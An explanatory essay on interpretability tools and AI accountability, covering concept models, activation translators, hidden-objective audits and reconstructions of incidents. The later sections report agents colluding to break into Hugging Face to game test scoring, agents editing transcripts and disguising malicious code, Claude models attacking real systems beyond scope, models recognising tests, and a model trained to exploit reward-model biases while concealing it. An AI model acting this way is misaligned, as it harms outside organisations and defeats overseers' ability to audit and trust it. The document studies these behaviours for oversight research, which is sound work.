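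*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage in jointly trained models. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that Mahinpei and colleagues then found leakage in sequentially trained models. This second finding is more surprising because *g* learns nothing about the final answer in sequential training. But *g*'s confidence still varies with other features of the image, and *f* can learn to use that variation.

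*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) explains that leakage does not directly affect a model's performance, so a developer can easily miss it. The developer can test for it by predicting the answer using only concepts that should be irrelevant. If the prediction succeeds, the concept scores contain information beyond what their labels describe.

The simplest remedy is to train *f* on true yes-or-no labels and round the scores when the model is in use. Both 0.71 and 0.79 then become 1, so the model can no longer tell A from B, which at least shows the developer that the list needs another concept. Alternatively, the developer can give *f* a separate channel for whatever the list misses. Koh and colleagues warned that this channel may also contain information about the named concepts, so that correcting one of them no longer has a clean effect.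 *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that performance can fall substantially without such a channel. A developer with an incomplete list therefore has to choose between a weaker model and one that uses unnamed information.

Results from 2026 suggest that leakage is avoidable but still common. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. The original design had an average leakage of 0.05, and two more flexible ones had about 0.1. The fourth scored almost zero, but only because it predicted the answer from the image instead of its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model predicts from its concepts.

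*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) introduced a design that showed no leakage in two tests. In the first, the researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so the labels no longer matched the pictures, and retrained the model. A model that still gives good answers after this must be getting them from something other than the concepts. In the second, they replaced all the scores with true values, which lowers accuracy if *f* relied on anything more than the concepts. A "label-free" model, which uses no human concept labels, leaked strongly. This matters for larger systems because nobody can label a language model's training text by hand.

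### Guide Labs's language model

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. The company describes the model in detail in an August 2026 report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

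A language model summarises the text it is working on as a long list of numbers, *h*, and from this calculates a score for every word it could produce. Steerling first splits the list into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

Here *k* is the contribution of 33,732 "known" concepts that were named before training. *u* is the contribution of about 100,000 "discovered" concepts, which the model forms during training to cover what the known ones miss. People can examine these afterwards and try to name them. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling and another for broken Unicode characters. The residual, *ε*, is whatever remains.

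The last step of the calculation is linear, so each word's score is also an exact sum of contributions, one from each concept and one from the residual. The model uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts for any word.

The three parts add up to *h* exactly because the residual is defined as the remainder, so they would do so even if the concepts captured nothing. Guide Labs acknowledges this, and therefore trained the model to keep the residual small. According to the company, concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the total size of the contributions to a word's score. But this figure combines known and discovered concepts, so the share from named concepts could be much lower.

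Guide Labs also tried removing the residual, and its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports only a small effect on several benchmarks. But small models trained without a residual from the start lost so much ability that the company decided to keep one. As with the birds, language seems to need some information that is not on the list of named concepts.

To limit leakage, Guide Labs initially replaced the model's own concept scores with the concept labels during training. It gradually phased this out because the model has no labels when it is in use. Late in the main training run, the known and discovered concepts began to carry overlapping information. Further training reduced the overlap but did not eliminate it.

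On seven benchmarks, Steerling averaged 51.6 per cent. Six other models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 per cent, and Guide Labs points out that their developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models also differ in their training data, so the comparison cannot isolate how the concepts affect performance. Guide Labs got better evidence by training smaller models with and without the concept module. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Outsiders would struggle to repeat this test, because the company published software for running Steerling but not the code for training it.

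### What a user can trace in Clarity

In June 2026, Guide Labs opened Clarity, a chatbot based on Steerling, to invited users. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) reports that users can click on a passage of an answer to see the concepts behind it and the training texts that most resemble it, and that they can also amplify or suppress a concept.

The August report illustrates the display with an answer to someone who asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The top concepts for one passage of the answer are "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets", "Retail Speculative Trading", "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address". These are topics and features of style, and they don't show how the model concluded that one stock is too risky. By contrast, if a model detects a bone spur in a particular patient, a radiologist can check whether it is there.

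If a lender used such a model to assess the loan applicant, the list might include "household debt", but it would not show whether the model had compared her 45 per cent with a limit of 40 or had misread the figure. Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand the entire model. The concepts explain how the last step produced each word, but the processing before it remains as opaque as in other language models.

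The link to training data is looser still. Guide Labs divided its training text into about 11 billion passages and used a different model to make a numerical summary of each. To trace an output from Steerling, the system converts it into the same format and searches for the closest matches. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (March 2026) described this as tracing an output to the documents that "shaped it", but the August report states that the method measures similarity, not causation. If a false claim in an answer also appears in a retrieved document, that document may be the source, but the model might have given the same answer without it.

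### Does suppressing a concept correct the model?

Guide Labs tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts, with an AI judge scoring how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well it read. At the end of the main training run, steering produced text that expressed the concepts more strongly than a written request did, but the text read less well. Steering's combined score was 1.02 out of 2, against 1.16 for the request. About a third of the concepts never became active. After the company trained the model to respond to steering, the score rose to 1.15, roughly what the written request had scored on the earlier version.

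Suppression might be more useful, since models often mention things that users have asked them to avoid. Plant and Guo asked Clarity to describe a computer scientist and got a male-centred answer. When they suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the answer became gender-neutral, and they concluded that people could have more confidence in using the chatbot to support hiring. One neutral description is poor evidence for that, because an employer would need to know whether the model rates equally qualified men and women the same. The employer could test this by changing only the names on a set of applications.

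Suppression may have worked in this example because the concept covers words such as "man", or because it contained information about gender that its name does not mention. Guide Labs's report gives a similar hypothetical example of leakage, in which a concept called "sports" also encodes gender. In that case, the calculated contribution would be correct, but the name would be incomplete.

An online forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training the scores to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts have no effect on its decisions. The design partly addresses this objection because each concept's contribution is a term in the word's score, but it does not guarantee that the concept's name describes everything in that term.

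Independent evidence is scarce. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study that used Steerling, concludes that mechanistic methods cannot correct language models' errors even when the internal representations are nearly perfect. However, it says the model's concepts come from a "curated medical atlas", whereas Guide Labs classifies only about 8 per cent of them as medical.

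### Who chose the 33,732 names

The X-ray model's concepts come from an established medical grading system, so a radiologist who disagrees with one can argue with colleagues about a shared standard. A language model named almost all of Steerling's concepts. Guide Labs first had it attach about 500 million tags to passages from 6.6 million documents. Software then grouped the tags, and the language model rated each group for coherence and wrote a name and description for those that passed. The company itself drew up only about 126 concepts, covering tone, demographic groups and topics relevant to alignment.

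To check some of the names, Guide Labs showed nine annotators words associated with 100 of the concepts, without the names. The annotators found a recognisable idea in 55 per cent of their responses and found the words incoherent in 17 per cent. Annotators then rated competing names for 34 concepts. The AI's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. This is good evidence that a language model can name a group of related words, but it does not establish that the name matches what the concept means inside Steerling. Guide Labs used an AI judge to assess that match, which it scored at 3.77 out of 5.

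Guide Labs is responsible for the list even though software wrote most of it, because the company chose the documents, set the thresholds and adopted the names. An employer that suppresses "Person-Role Nouns" is responsible for relying on the list. The employer may have to repeat its checks when the model changes. Known concepts can keep their names in a new version, but the discovered ones form anew each time Guide Labs trains a model from scratch.

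MYCIN's Rule 578 carried the name of the physician who wrote it and the date of its last change. Nobody could review all 33,732 concepts that thoroughly, but an employer that depends on five of them could record who tested each one, on which version of the model, and what else changed when the tester suppressed it.

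## Reading the internal activity of large language models

Guide Labs fixed a list of named concepts before it trained Steerling, but the developers of an ordinary language model have no such list. They write the program that trains the model, and the training adjusts billions of weights until the model predicts text well. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, contrasts this with a food delivery app. The app lets customers tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. Nobody programmed Claude to write a particular sentence, so an investigator has no written rule to examine.

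Researchers study activations instead, the numbers a model calculates on the way from input to output. In the loan network, the weights were the same for every applicant, but the activations *a* and *b* depended on the applicant's figures. For the applicant in the example, they came to 1.325 and 0.995. At every layer, a large language model calculates thousands of activations for each word or part of a word. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from these activations what the model is computing.

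### Splitting an activation into labelled directions

The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on a model's activations. It rebuilds each activation *h*, a list of numbers, as a sum of a few learned directions:

*h* = *s*₁*v*₁ + *s*₂*v*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*v*ₙ + *ε*

Each *v* is a direction, which is also a list of numbers, and each *s* measures how strongly that direction is active. The remainder, *ε*, is the part of the activation that the sum misses. The formula leaves out a term that is the same for every activation. In a common version, training minimises ‖*ε*‖² + λ(*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ). The second term penalises every non-zero strength, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one activation.

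The equation resembles Steerling's, but Steerling calculates its output from its concepts and remainder, while an ordinary model calculates with *h* and does not use the autoencoder. The autoencoder's output is therefore a post-hoc explanation. The loan applicant's two activations can be explained in more than one way. Suppose researchers have found three directions and labelled (1, 0) "heavy debt", (0, 1) "missed payments" and (0.8, 0.6) "financial trouble".

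| Sum for the activation (1.325, 0.995) | Remainder | What an auditor reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 × (0.8, 0.6) | (0.005, 0.005) | Financial trouble |
| 1.325 × (1, 0) + 0.995 × (0, 1) | None | Heavy debt and missed payments |

Training favours the first row because its strengths add up to 1.65 rather than 2.32 and it leaves only a small remainder. The auditor then sees one vague concept instead of the two specific ones in the second row. The remainder hardly matters for this applicant, but it could determine whether someone very close to the lender's cut-off gets a loan.

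The labels are a separate source of error. To label a direction, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most strongly. For (0, 1) these would mostly be applicants with many missed payments, so researchers might label it "missed payments". But time in the job also raises *b*. Someone with no debts, no missed payments and 40 years in the same job has a *b* of 1.6, while someone with no debts, one missed payment and a brand-new job has a *b* of 1.2. An auditor who trusted the label would suspect the first person, rather than the second, of missing payments.

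An autoencoder for a large model can have millions of directions, too many for people to examine. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes software that has a language model label each direction and then scores the labels. Even perfect labels would cover only the directions the autoencoder has learned, and it may never learn a concept that was rare in its own training text.

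### Translating activations into text

Other tools describe an activation in sentences instead of a list of directions. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, but a question can suggest its own answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewording a question could shift such a tool's scores by 10 per cent in either direction, and that the tools gave confident false answers.

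Their own method asks no question. It uses three copies of the same model:

1. The first copy reads a text, and the researchers record one of its activations.
2. The second copy receives the activation and writes a description of it.
3. The third copy receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

Training rewards the second and third copies when the reproduction is close to the original. The researchers score the reproduction as 1 − *E*/*E*₀, where *E* is its average squared error and *E*₀ is the error from guessing the average activation every time. Their translators for Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation was missing from the descriptions.

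A description could score well without being true or even readable, since the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, which lowered the score only slightly. To give the translator a readable style, they had also started its training with summaries in which another Claude model guessed what a language model would be attending to. They acknowledge that this training introduces unknown biases.

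False statements are the more serious problem. When the model processed a text about Korean history, one description named a royal chronicle that was not in the text. Such errors were frequent, and further training did not reduce them. The general theme of a description was more reliable than its details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring words. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no equivalent source for checking claims about what the model was computing.

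The researchers tested some of these claims by intervening. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, had the third copy turn both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. Odd answers became much more common, which is good evidence that the description had captured something the model was using. The behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

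A description is most useful when it leads to something people can check without it. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and in places where nothing in the question suggested it. This led Anthropic to suspect faulty training data, and it found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. Anthropic could correct this fault even if the descriptions contained errors.

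The method takes a lot of computation because the translator writes about 500 words or parts of words for each activation. The researchers consider it impractical to cover every word of a transcript much longer than ten thousand words, so somebody has to choose which parts to examine.

### The 2025 auditing experiment

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find an objective that had been deliberately trained into a model. They first trained a version of Claude on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate and a bias against advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught Claude to exploit 47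 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, even at the user's expense.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what objective it had learned. Three had access to its weights, activations and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

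The fourth team lacked both access to the model's internals and the training data, so this result, though often cited in favour of reading internals, cannot separate their effects. Nobody can repeat the experiment with the same people, because they now know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a follow-up from July 2025, adds that auditors vary in skill and that there are too few experts for a statistically meaningful trial. Later experiments therefore use AI agents as the auditors.

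Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents in those experiments succeeded when their autoencoder was trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed when it was trained on other text. This suggests that success depended largely on the autoencoder's training data. The autoencoder may have served mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents.

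The researchers then tried the text translator on a model trained in the same way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to any training data, agents with the translator identified the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with under 3 per cent for agents with other tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found a description of this as a known bias of reward models. The translator helped agents see what the odd behaviours had in common, but did not help them find significantly more of them.

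Agents that could search the early training data often needed none of this, because a search for "reward model" turned up the invented study almost at once. Agents with the complete training data did worse because they assumed that the fault lay in the later stages and mostly searched there. But an outside investigator will rarely have the training data, and a real fault may not come from any particular document. A success rate of 12 to 15 per cent is most valuable in those cases, because it would otherwise be close to zero.

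### Reading a model or questioning it

Behaviour alone can reveal more than the fourth team's failure suggests. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

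With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best additional method raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. In this method, a second AI wrote the openings of many different texts, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

Tools that used the model's activations were less effective. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the milder training against confessing, these tools had an average success rate of 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for conversation. On models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, they made almost no difference. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Adjusting the activations to make the model more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

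The investigating agent was part of the problem. Some tools produced accurate clues, but the agent did not request them, could not distinguish them from noise, or failed to turn them into a hypothesis. The people pricing apartments had similar trouble even when the coefficient that explained the model's mistake was on their screens. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator and published before Anthropic released its text translator, so a stronger agent with newer tools might do better.

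### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in priorities. It had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that this has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on safety work expected to produce results within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has proved tractable, and tools that do this are the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

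One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If models write down less of what they compute, the monitors will have to detect more from the activations, and Anthropic will rely more heavily on tools it does not yet trust to work alone.

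*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier, from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems whose solution they can measure. Not everyone agrees that the larger goal is out of reach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. After ordinary improvements to the design of one image network, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. If this also holds for language models, researchers could label a model's own parts without needing an autoencoder, which leaves a remainder. The labels could still be wrong, as the loan network's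 *b* shows.

In October 2026 Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat, quantitative analysts at Barclays, presented a method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, a podcast from the trade publication Risk.net). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their translator can reveal traits that a model has inferred about a user, including gender, so such monitoring might alert a lender when its model has inferred an applicant's gender from a form that does not state it.

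The warning would not establish that her sex affected the decision. The lender could test that by changing the clues to her sex on the form and running the application again, which requires no access to activations. But the lender can only run this test for traits it has thought of, so monitoring would be more useful for the others.

### Models and human officials

Some lawyers think that if these tools let people inspect a model's reasoning, the model might be more fully accountable than any human administrator. An official can give reasons for a decision, but nobody can look inside the official's head to check them.

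*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) develops a careful version of this idea for American government. Agencies need experts to regulate complicated industries, but expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, Congress and the public to follow. The law has responded by requiring agencies to keep records and give reasons, so courts, which cannot judge the substance of a decision, often review the procedure instead. But the procedure has also become hard to follow. A recent change to a single number, the limit for fine particles in the air, took three years, drew 700,000 comments and had a 200-page explanatory preamble.

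Caputo wants agencies to use AI and to keep a dossier on each system that records its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Changing a model in a way that amounted to amending a rule would require a new public process. Courts would give more deference to agencies that had audited their systems properly. He thinks existing technology is good enough for this. He also suggests, as a "more speculative possibility", that interpretability and related research may one day allow "forms of substantive verification impossible with human administrators".

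The Robodebt inquiries show why that is attractive. Investigators had to infer much of what officials knew from emails and briefs. They could not take Mark Withnell back to February 2015, give him a different briefing and see what he did. An investigator can do something very similar with a model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes this point about discrimination in hiring, where it is straightforward to put the same question repeatedly to an AI system but not to a firm's human recruiters.

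This is an advantage over human officials, and it comes from rerunning the model rather than from reading its activations. But the same work goes too far in claiming that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. A model may recognise a test and behave differently, as an official may during an inspection. In one safety test that gave Claude the chance to take destructive actions while writing code, Anthropic's translator found signs that the model had recognised the test in 16 per cent of cases, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26 per cent on a standard set of programming problems and under 1 per cent in ordinary conversations. These percentages are useful for comparing situations but are not exact measurements. They also support the case for looking inside models, because the model's answers alone would have given the testers no sign of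 this recognition.

A description of an activation is much weaker evidence about a particular decision. Suppose a court asks why a model refused a disability benefit, and the translator mentions suspected fraud. That description might be right or wrong. A careful court would treat it as a lead to be confirmed, perhaps by removing the suspicious detail from the file and running the case again. An official's own explanation may also be false, but lawyers can cross-examine the official.

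Deferring to audits has a related weakness, because an audit can miss a hidden behaviour. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and an audit detects it 58 per cent of the time, the best rate in AuditBench, and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. A court deciding how far to defer would need to know how often the auditor catches deliberately planted faults, and agencies could be required to find this out.

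Courts and auditors would also need access that they mostly lack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to models' internals and training data as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Even a serious incident may not change this. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, could not even question the main model involved, and the investigators relied mostly on what the agents had written. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report.

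Full access to a model would still not show what the people around it did. Robodebt's formula contained no trace of the legal advice that officials had kept from the Ombudsman. An agency that uses a language model will likewise have staff who chose it, read the audit and decided what to tell the minister. In Bovens's terms, the staff and the agency are the actors. The model has no job or reputation to lose, although a court can order the agency to withdraw it.

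Caputo's dossier would help with the human side by showing what the agency had tested and when the system changed. But the comparison with officials would hold in a particular case only if the agency had also kept a working copy of each version it used. Without one, a court could not rerun the decision if the developer had withdrawn the model before the appeal, just as it could not rerun the decision of an official who had died.

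## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in: reconstructing what AI agents did from their written reasoning

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while working on cybersecurity exercises that OpenAI had set to test them. OpenAI had intended them to work separately, without internet access, but hundreds of them cooperated in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its tests, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets.

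Nobody directed the individual steps, so investigators could not ask a person why the agents took them. But the agents had written down their reasoning as they worked. Their transcripts contained whole sentences about plans, doubts and reasons, whereas Uber's record of the Tempe crash consisted of object classes, positions and predicted paths.

### Six days at OpenAI

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its unedited chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a message board they built themselves. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

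At first OpenAI gave the investigators only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample could not show how many agents used the board but stayed out of the attack. After METR noted this limitation, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, some of which were in the first set. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Many transcripts had gaps, so they could read only a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

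The agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Every alteration METR found was a small and obvious test, but METR could not rule out others it had missed.

Many transcripts were millions of words long, so the investigators had to give most of the reading to other AI agents. These reading agents used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One analysis did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code with an innocent-looking description. The model doing the reading, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also run about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. METR did not catch it lying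 but was not confident that it would have noticed if it had.

Even short passages were hard for people to follow. The agents wrote to one another in strings of capitals and abbreviations, which other agents seemed to understand immediately. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of a project. The investigators learned that it was an agent's name only on the third visit, more than two weeks after the first.

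### What the transcripts and messages established

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that about 1,200 used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and that roughly 700 of these took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. Some agents coordinated others, and one of these coordinators issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that originated with it. Agents also gathered information for the others at the risk of failing their own exercises.

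METR concluded that the intruders mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, whereas Hugging Face's investigation had indicated that they wanted the answers to the test. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises in the set were impossible to solve as instructed, and many agents had one of these. They were looking for a general way to make a failed attempt pass. They believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI had not implemented that check.

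A log of actions alone would have shown the break-in but probably not the false belief behind much of the agents' work. The transcripts also showed that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They still joined because they expected the attack to help the group and were inclined to help their "peers".

METR's findings depend on the written reasoning to different degrees:

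| Finding | Main evidence | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack | Messages and recorded actions | Missing records, or mistakes by the AI readers |
| Agents assigned work to one another | Messages, matched to the agents that wrote and read them | The same |
| They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked | Written reasoning, supported by the messages and by what the agents worked on | The same, or agents wrote down reasons that were not the real ones |

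The investigation could not establish how training had produced the behaviour, because METR and OpenAI had agreed to leave that out. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain why they followed one another's requests, but METR could not pursue it. The investigators also could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, so they could not change one fact in a transcript and see whether the agent still joined the attack.

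### How unfaithful reasoning can still be useful

Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts and knows that agents broke a rule in 100 of them. In 80 of those 100, the agent wrote that it was going beyond its task. The same admission appears in 9 of the other 900. A monitor that flags the admission catches 80 per cent of the violations, and 80 of its 89 alarms are correct. The monitor works equally well if the agents would have broken the rule without writing the admission, or if they gave a false reason for breaking it.

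*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests the two properties separately. In the first study, the open model DeepSeek-14B checked pieces of code for security flaws. The researchers found a pattern in its activations associated with the written step of identifying a flaw. When they suppressed this pattern, the model changed its verdict on 15 of 59 pieces of code. Suppressing random patterns changed 5 to 11 verdicts. The difference is some evidence that the written step reflected something the model was using.

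A jury of three other AI models then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury was given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, yet its grade matched the human grade in only 42 per cent of cases. Grading every analysis as correct would have matched in 53 per cent. The jury did no better when the researchers repeated the test with analyses from two larger models. Across all three sets, it marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It unanimously accepted one analysis describing a memory error that could not occur. A human expert given the same material agreed with the original human grades far more often than the jury did.

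The evidence of faithfulness here is modest, since 15 changed verdicts is not far above 11. It is clearer that the jury accepted plausible mistakes even though it had everything it needed, which is a reason for caution about the AI readers METR relied on. METR gave its readers a different task and a newer model, so the jury's error rate does not apply to them.

In the second study, DeepSeek-14B answered multiple-choice questions that sometimes came with a note that an expert favoured a wrong option. An AI monitor correctly sorted 22 cases by whether the model had switched to the expert's option. A rule based only on the final answer did just as well, because whenever the model changed its answer, it chose the expert's option. In a selected set of cases, the model mentioned the expert in 73 per cent of its chains of thought, but seven attempts to locate the expert's influence inside the model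 failed. It therefore remained unknown whether the written reasoning faithfully reflected how the model reached its answers.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about written reasoning should list the links it depends on and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. Under this scheme, METR's count of attackers does not depend on the link between the agents' computation and their written reasoning, but its conclusion about their motive does. Nobody has tested that link for the main model, so the conclusion about motive is conditional on the link holding.

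### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

Most written reasoning is too loose to check mechanically. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* by using computer-generated arithmetic problems, for which software can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained small language models on valid solutions with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems.

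In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). To find the number of organs in a manatee, the solution should add the glands to the ilea. Adding the number of manatees in a marsh to the ilea instead gives the same total, but the step makes no sense, and the researchers' software rejects it.

| Operations needed | Correct answers out of 4,096 | Correct answers with an invalid solution |
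|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 31.6% |

On the longest problems, a reader could find the errors in just over half of these invalid solutions only by comparing each solution with its problem. The researchers had trained the model only on valid solutions and given it no reason to hide anything.

The researchers also trained models on damaged solutions. One model learned from solutions to unrelated problems. It answered 82 per cent of problems within the training range correctly, although every solution it wrote was for some other problem. A model trained to give only the answer scored 88 per cent, so the mismatched solutions evidently did not help. Unreadable text can still help a model, however. When the researchers scrambled the first 30 per cent of the sentences in each training solution, the model solved 75 per cent of the 15-operation problems,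 compared with 25 per cent for the model that wrote no solution.

Puduppully and colleagues cite METR's investigation as an example of people interpreting agents' reasoning, and they warn against assuming that reasoning which is reliable on familiar tasks will be reliable on unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's agents were in a very unfamiliar situation. But Puduppully's team studied tiny models and did not test faithfulness. An agent's transcript can also be checked against its actions, while an arithmetic solution can't. If an agent writes that it will ask the others for help and then posts a request, the action confirms the plan. Statements about what the agent believed can't be confirmed in this way.

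### What Claude appeared to believe

Anthropic had to withdraw a conclusion of this kind. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Because Claude repeatedly described the internet as part of a simulation, Anthropic reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets believing the targets were simulated.

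In a fuller assessment on 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably did, but during the incident the model had clearly acknowledged this for only 1 per cent of them.

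That comparison overstates the gap, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, whereas the model in the incident often did not address the issue. Yet the model described 72 per cent of the evidence as simulated, which is hard to reconcile with the copies' judgement.

In a second, more informative test, Anthropic reran the model from a point just before it committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45 per cent, much as before. If believing it was in a simulation had been the main reason for these actions, they should have become rarer.

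The belief did influence the model somewhat. When Anthropic added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. All these reruns started from a transcript in which the model had already left the exercise, so they may exaggerate its persistence.

The written reasoning could mislead software as well as people. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads chains of thought after the event. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. The monitor caught the other two incidents that Anthropic analysed in depth. In one of those, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote plainly that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was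 part of the exercise.

Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. A model's recent activity could therefore outweigh an organisation's clear written instruction.

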